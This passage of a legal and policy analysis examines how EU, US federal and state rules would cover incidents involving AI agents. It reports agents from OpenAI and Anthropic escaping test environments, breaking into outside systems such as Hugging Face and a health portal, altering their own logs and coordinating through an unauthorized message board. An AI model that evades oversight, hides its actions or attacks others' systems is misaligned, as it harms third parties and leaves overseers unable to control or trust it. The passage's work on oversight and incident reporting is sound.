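The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading, while establishing that a chatbot contributed to a death can take time.

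The five-day deadline covers the theft of weights, which SB 53 makes reportable only if somebody is killed or injured. But the Code's deadlines apply to serious incidents, and Article 3(49) has no category for cybersecurity. A company whose weights had been stolen could argue that it had nothing to report because nobody had yet suffered any of the four listed harms. The experts clearly intended such thefts to be reported, but a voluntary code can't widen a definition in a statute. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

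The first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also say what it has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do. While the incident continues, the company must send an interim report at least every four weeks with whatever else it has learned.

The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and any related patterns in the company's monitoring data, such as near misses. A skipped safety check should therefore appear there if it contributed to the harm, although it wouldn't require a report on its own.

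If OpenAI's agent had broken into a French health portal instead of an Australian one, and the break-in had counted as a serious incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on August 11, so its first report would have been due on August 16, 25 days before it emailed Services Australia. It would not have had to send that report to the portal's operators, who would have relied on the AI Office to warn them unless OpenAI chose to do so itself.

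### What the Code reveals about safety procedures

The AI Office is more likely to learn of a harmless lapse from the routine documents the Code requires. Before putting a model on the market, a company must send the AI Office a model report, as the Dutch organization ALLAI (2025) explains. The report describes the model, how the company assessed and reduced the model's risks, and why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time.

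The company must also adopt a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The same deadline applies to every update, which must come with an explanation of what changed and why. At least once a year, the company must assess whether it has followed the framework, and record and explain any departures from it. The AI Office would learn a lot about safety-process failures from these assessments if companies completed them honestly.

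If a developer's framework requires it to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and its staff skip the test and release the model, the model report will either lack a result or contain a false one. The AI Office can ask about a missing result, and false information could lead to a fine. The developer could remove the test from its framework, but it would have to tell the AI Office within days and explain why. If it never put the model on the EU market, though, it wouldn't have to submit a model report, and the office might never learn about the test.

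The Code also requires companies to decide who oversees, manages, and monitors systemic risk, and who checks that the others are doing their jobs. These people must have adequate resources, and the company must not retaliate against workers who share safety concerns with the authorities. But the Code has no rule about executives' outside investments, so the AI Office could learn who is responsible for a decision without learning that this person owns part of a supplier.

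All these documents rely heavily on companies' own accounts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which three policy organizations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results.

### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty. Companies that don't sign are still subject to Article 55, but they aren't bound by the Code's deadlines and must show compliance in some other way. If Google reported a cyberattack by its agents after 12 days, it would be a week past the Code's deadline, but if Meta did so, the Commission would have to argue that the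 delay was "undue" under Article 55.

### Whether a break-in during testing counts

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Most of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. As Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers say the exemption means the Act does not cover testing.

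Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, also read it this way. They complained that the gap leaves Europeans at the mercy of dangerous experiments, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), an AFP report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagreed, saying the Act can apply from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market, as a cyberattack might.

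Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. That requirement would have little effect on a new model if everything before its release were exempt. A defence lawyer would reply that "development" refers to further work on a model already on the market.

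The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory, so it doesn't fit well when a model escapes and attacks a real company.

OpenAI's position over Hugging Face may be weaker than these general arguments suggest, because its agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as on an unreleased model. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release wouldn't cover its later tests of that model.

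The Commission's position isn't entirely clear. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense for reporting, since a company can report an escape only after it happens, but it works less well for prevention. If no duty applies until the model escapes, the Commission will struggle to penalize a developer for testing it in an insecure environment.

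Yet the Commission seems to be considering that case. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To win on that theory, the Commission would have to show that the duty to assess risk applied while the models were still in the laboratory. No EU court appears to have decided the question.

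### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI and Anthropic have acted as though they should tell the EU about at least some of these incidents. Commission officials said on July 31, 2026, that both companies had told them about their break-ins before the public knew, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. These private briefings weren't necessarily formal incident reports, and the officials said they expected more information. California officials, by contrast, concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach.

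In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' takeover of the German wiki. Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any of the Code's deadlines.

OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents the missing report as a breach of EU rules, but the article says the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have decided that this one didn't qualify.

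The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that the companies send incident reports but that these don't give Brussels an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Code directs signatories to look for incidents, including by following media reports and making it easy for outsiders to report problems, but they may miss agents whose actions leave no obvious victim.

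### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The Commission can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the company to withdraw it.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a careless answer may lead to a fine even if the original incident broke no rule.

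The Commission first used these powers in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29 and divides them into two sets. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data, so most recipients weren't under suspicion over rogue agents.

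On October 9, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin relays a report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents they had had, which ones affected the EU, and how they had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) says the replies arrived on November 24.

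Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have opened proceedings since then and has not announced any fine under these rules.

If the Commission does proceed, timing may be a problem because the Hugging Face breach happened in July, when the duty to report already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish it for anything it did before August 2. A failure to report that continued after that date would be a safer basis for a penalty than the breach itself.

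The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. It may need those companies' cooperation too. AFP reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got permission to test Anthropic's Mythos model only after months of negotiation, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. Benifei has asked the Commission to give the AI Office enough staff, money and independence to act quickly.

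### What listed companies must publish

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation may require a listed company to publish the facts in its AI Act incident reports, although the AI Act itself doesn't require developers to send those reports to investors. The company must disclose as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. A skipped safety check or an executive's conflict of interest could qualify. US securities law has no such general duty. The company may delay disclosure to protect a legitimate interest, such as fixing a security flaw before attackers hear of it, as long as it keeps the information confidential and doesn't mislead the public. The duty applies only to companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities on an EU market. OpenAI is private,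 while Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta list their shares in the United States. Europeans can buy some of these shares on German exchanges, but the duty doesn't apply if the company never sought or approved that trading.

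## Federal inquiries, bills and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, as the EU's AI Act does. In 2026 federal and state officials instead used consumer-protection law, which forbids companies from deceiving their customers. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records and introduced several reporting bills, none of which had passed by early December. The White House persuaded six companies to promise internal controls and outside audits, but the promise is not legally binding.

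### When a safety claim deceives customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. It treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed. States have similar laws, and they apply to private companies as well as listed ones.

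Suppose a developer says on its website that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, but its staff skip the test for one model. This law doesn't require the developer to report the lapse. If the statement stays on the website, however, the developer is making a false claim to its customers, and the FTC or a state could sue. The developer could avoid further liability by deleting the statement, which would leave the public knowing even less about its testing.

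In 2020, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of claiming to encrypt meetings end to end while keeping keys that could have let it access them. The FTC didn't need to show that Zoom had listened to anyone. Zoom paid no fine, but it agreed to regular outside assessments of its security and to notify the FTC of data breaches. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require it to report incidents even if Congress never passed a reporting law.

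Consumer law treats silence much as securities law does under *Macquarie*. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel on their drivers, the FTC reasoned that saying nothing about a danger usually isn't deceptive. Silence can still be unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid. A company's silence about a skipped check that hurt nobody would be hard to call unfair under that test. Silence about a leadership conflict would be even harder, since few people choose a chatbot based on what the company's chief executive owns.

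### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit that examined the agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). METR may have useful evidence, but other evaluators might hesitate to investigate an incident if it could draw them into a federal inquiry.

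On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, of about 50 pages each. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC can use the marketing and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its registration statement, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but didn't name them.

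OpenAI said safety remained a priority and that it would work constructively with the FTC, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. As of November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, and it doesn't appear to have done so since.

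The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that logs showed the AI systems had followed instructions rather than acting on their own. His account is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate. A deception case would depend on whether the company had described its safeguards truthfully, so it wouldn't require resolving this disagreement.

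Even a successful case might not cost the company much at first. ABC News notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the claim also breaks a specific rule. Otherwise, it usually has to obtain an order and then show the company violated it.

### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally under its deceptive-practices law and for negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and other claims. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted a misleading assurance to each of 100,000 Floridians as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, a thousand times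 SB 53's limit for a single violation.

The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. If Florida can prove that, it won't matter that no law required OpenAI to publish the warnings.

Also in June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena requires a company to provide information but is not an accusation of lawbreaking. No joint lawsuit appears to have followed, but eight states filed separate suits on October 14, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Six of them had signed the May letter asking the SEC to examine Altman's investments. OpenAI replied that "no system is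 perfect" and said it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

These suits mainly concern what ChatGPT says to its users. California's November suit comes closer to treating a safety-process failure as deception. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That account may help OpenAI answer the charge that it knowingly let the attack continue, but it makes the claim of constant oversight harder to defend.

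OpenAI could argue that the way it isolates its unreleased models doesn't influence people's choice of ChatGPT. That may be true of someone who uses it for recipes, but a business that lets OpenAI's agents into its own computer systems has much more reason to care whether OpenAI can control them. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the breach, according to the Associated Press. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

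### Hawley's request for records

The breach also led to inquiries in Congress. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions and requested answers and documents by October 1. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he asked why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing signs of rogue activity. He also asked about every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

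Hawley wrote that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the METR assessment he cited didn't determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Internal messages might show when it did, so the documents he requested matter more than another published account of the attack. Hawley also complained that the investigators couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

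OpenAI replied that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither side appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI gave Hawley the documents. Members of the House had earlier asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by August 24, and it gave them some of the logs a week late. One of the members, Greg Casar, complained that letting "hand-picked investigators" in for six supervised days was no substitute for releasing the records.

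OpenAI could decline Hawley's request, like James Comer's in May, without legal penalty. If a committee with subpoena power issued a subpoena, the company would have to comply or contest it. The Senate could ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, or refer a refusal to the Justice Department, though prosecutors might decline the case. Even with a subpoena, a committee can't fine a company for the original breach or order it to change its tests.

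A company that knowingly makes a materially false statement to a congressional investigation may be committing a crime, even if it answers voluntarily. Leaving a question unanswered therefore carried less legal risk for OpenAI than answering it falsely.

Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January 2027 because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups have signalled that the oversight agenda will include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. New chairs could issue subpoenas instead of requests, including for the conflict-of-interest records that the House Oversight Committee requested from Altman in May.

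### The federal bills

Several bills would give the federal government this kind of information without an inquiry after each incident. The table compares four of them with the older Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

| Bill | What would trigger a duty | Department in charge | Clock or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A technical incident or fault | Homeland Security | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |
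| FRONTIER Act | A safety incident | Commerce | Civil or criminal penalties for defying an order to suspend development |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous behaviour or abilities, or the theft of weights | Commerce | 7 days from discovery |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | An acute national security risk at a large Pentagon supplier | Defense | 72 hours |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developing a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Energy | Daily fines |

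The Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, is mainly about the power to slow down or shut off dangerous systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that it would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would also have to report incidents and faults to the government and set up a formal response procedure, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

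The most direct answer to the gaps in state law is the AI Incident Reporting Act from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which carries his announcement, lists these reportable events:

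- A model tries to evade human oversight or resists shutdown.
- Someone steals a model's weights or gains unauthorized access to them.
- A model shows abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Evidence emerges that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself.
- A model creates other risks, including chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

None of these requires anyone to have been hurt, so the bill would cover near misses that California, New York and Illinois leave out. Developers could report what they knew within seven days and add details later. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Moran's announcement mentions no penalty for failing to report and no effect on state laws.

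OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill, because its agents altered their own logs. If OpenAI discovered the breach by July 21, when it announced its role, the report would have been due by July 28. The Medicare portal break-in is harder to classify, because the bill's announcement doesn't list unauthorized access to someone else's computers. The break-in would be reportable only if Commerce decided that it revealed a dangerous ability or an attempt to escape oversight.

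The Pentagon bill would apply only to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in defence AI contracts. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that these suppliers would also have to report suspected theft of or tampering with their models when they bid, and update their information at least every 90 days. The government could write such requirements into its contracts, but a developer could avoid them by giving up the contracts. The bill might not cover Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon left it out of a set of agreements in May.

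The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would instead let the Energy Department test models before release. Developers would have to provide code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and "scheming behavior". Officials could find a dangerous ability that the developer had missed or never tested for. But they wouldn't learn from these tests that an earlier version of the model had attacked another company.

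Judging by descriptions from their sponsors and the press, none of these bills would make a skipped check reportable in itself or cover leadership conflicts. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect some employees who reported a skipped check, but it wouldn't require the company to report it.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would affect existing state laws the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The bill would require frontier developers to write risk plans, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

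Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the federal definition of an incident were as narrow as the states', developers would have fewer forms to file and the authorities would learn little more. The larger draft from which the bill came would have left general consumer-protection laws in place, so a state that lost its own reporting rule could still have sued developers over deceptive safety claims.

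Trahan has since been reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require developers to report more kinds of incidents. That would let California widen its definition without waiting for Congress. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

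OpenAI said on September 9 that it wanted to work with Congress on "mandatory national AI safety requirements". A national law could spare the company from stricter state rules, depending on which version of the FRONTIER Act prevailed. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in June that the company wanted the government to be more involved in overseeing AI development, as Mandiner reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 calling for a slower pace. Trump dismissed such calls two days later, saying regulation could drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

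### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. Each company promised four things:

1. It will run "robust internal controls" to monitor its models and make sure that they don't hack other systems.
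2. An internal team will check that the controls work and fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from these teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the four commitments, a competent auditor might well discover a skipped safety check but would have to tell only the company's directors. The company would not have to tell the government, investors or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies can choose their own auditors and that the accord sets no common testing method. Asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding.

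The administration soon went beyond the accord. On October 4, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair. The group told AI companies that reporting and fixing incidents was a national security duty rather than voluntary. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the group would check compliance or what sanctions it could impose.

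Clayton said on October 17 that the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He gave the example of incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. The group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations.

### What breaking the accord could trigger

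The accord creates no penalty for breaking it, but signing it was a public statement, and deception law applies to public statements. If one of the companies still has no outside auditor in late 2027 but cites the accord when selling its models to hospitals, the FTC or a state attorney general would have a good argument that it had deceived its customers. It is easy to check whether a company has an auditor, and a hospital could reasonably rely on the claim when choosing a supplier.

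The promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce. Courts often dismiss such vague praise as puffery, meaning boasts that no sensible customer would take as fact. The FTC recently took a generous view of corporate claims when it told a court in Washington, D.C., on December 4 that the city's climate suit against four oil companies targeted puffery, product claims and omissions that didn't amount to deception (Lotshaw, 2026, *FTC Backs Oil Cos. Against DC Climate Deception Suit*). If the FTC reads the accord the same way, states will have to bring the harder cases.

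A developer could also argue in its defence that it meant to keep the promise when it signed and later changed its plans. That defence would be weak if the developer kept telling customers that it complied, and stronger if it had publicly withdrawn from the accord.

Investors might also have a claim. If a signatory told people buying its shares that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls when none had, the antifraud rule could apply. Investors would still have to show that the false statement was material, but it would be easier to explain to a jury that no audit took place than that a safeguard was less robust than promised.
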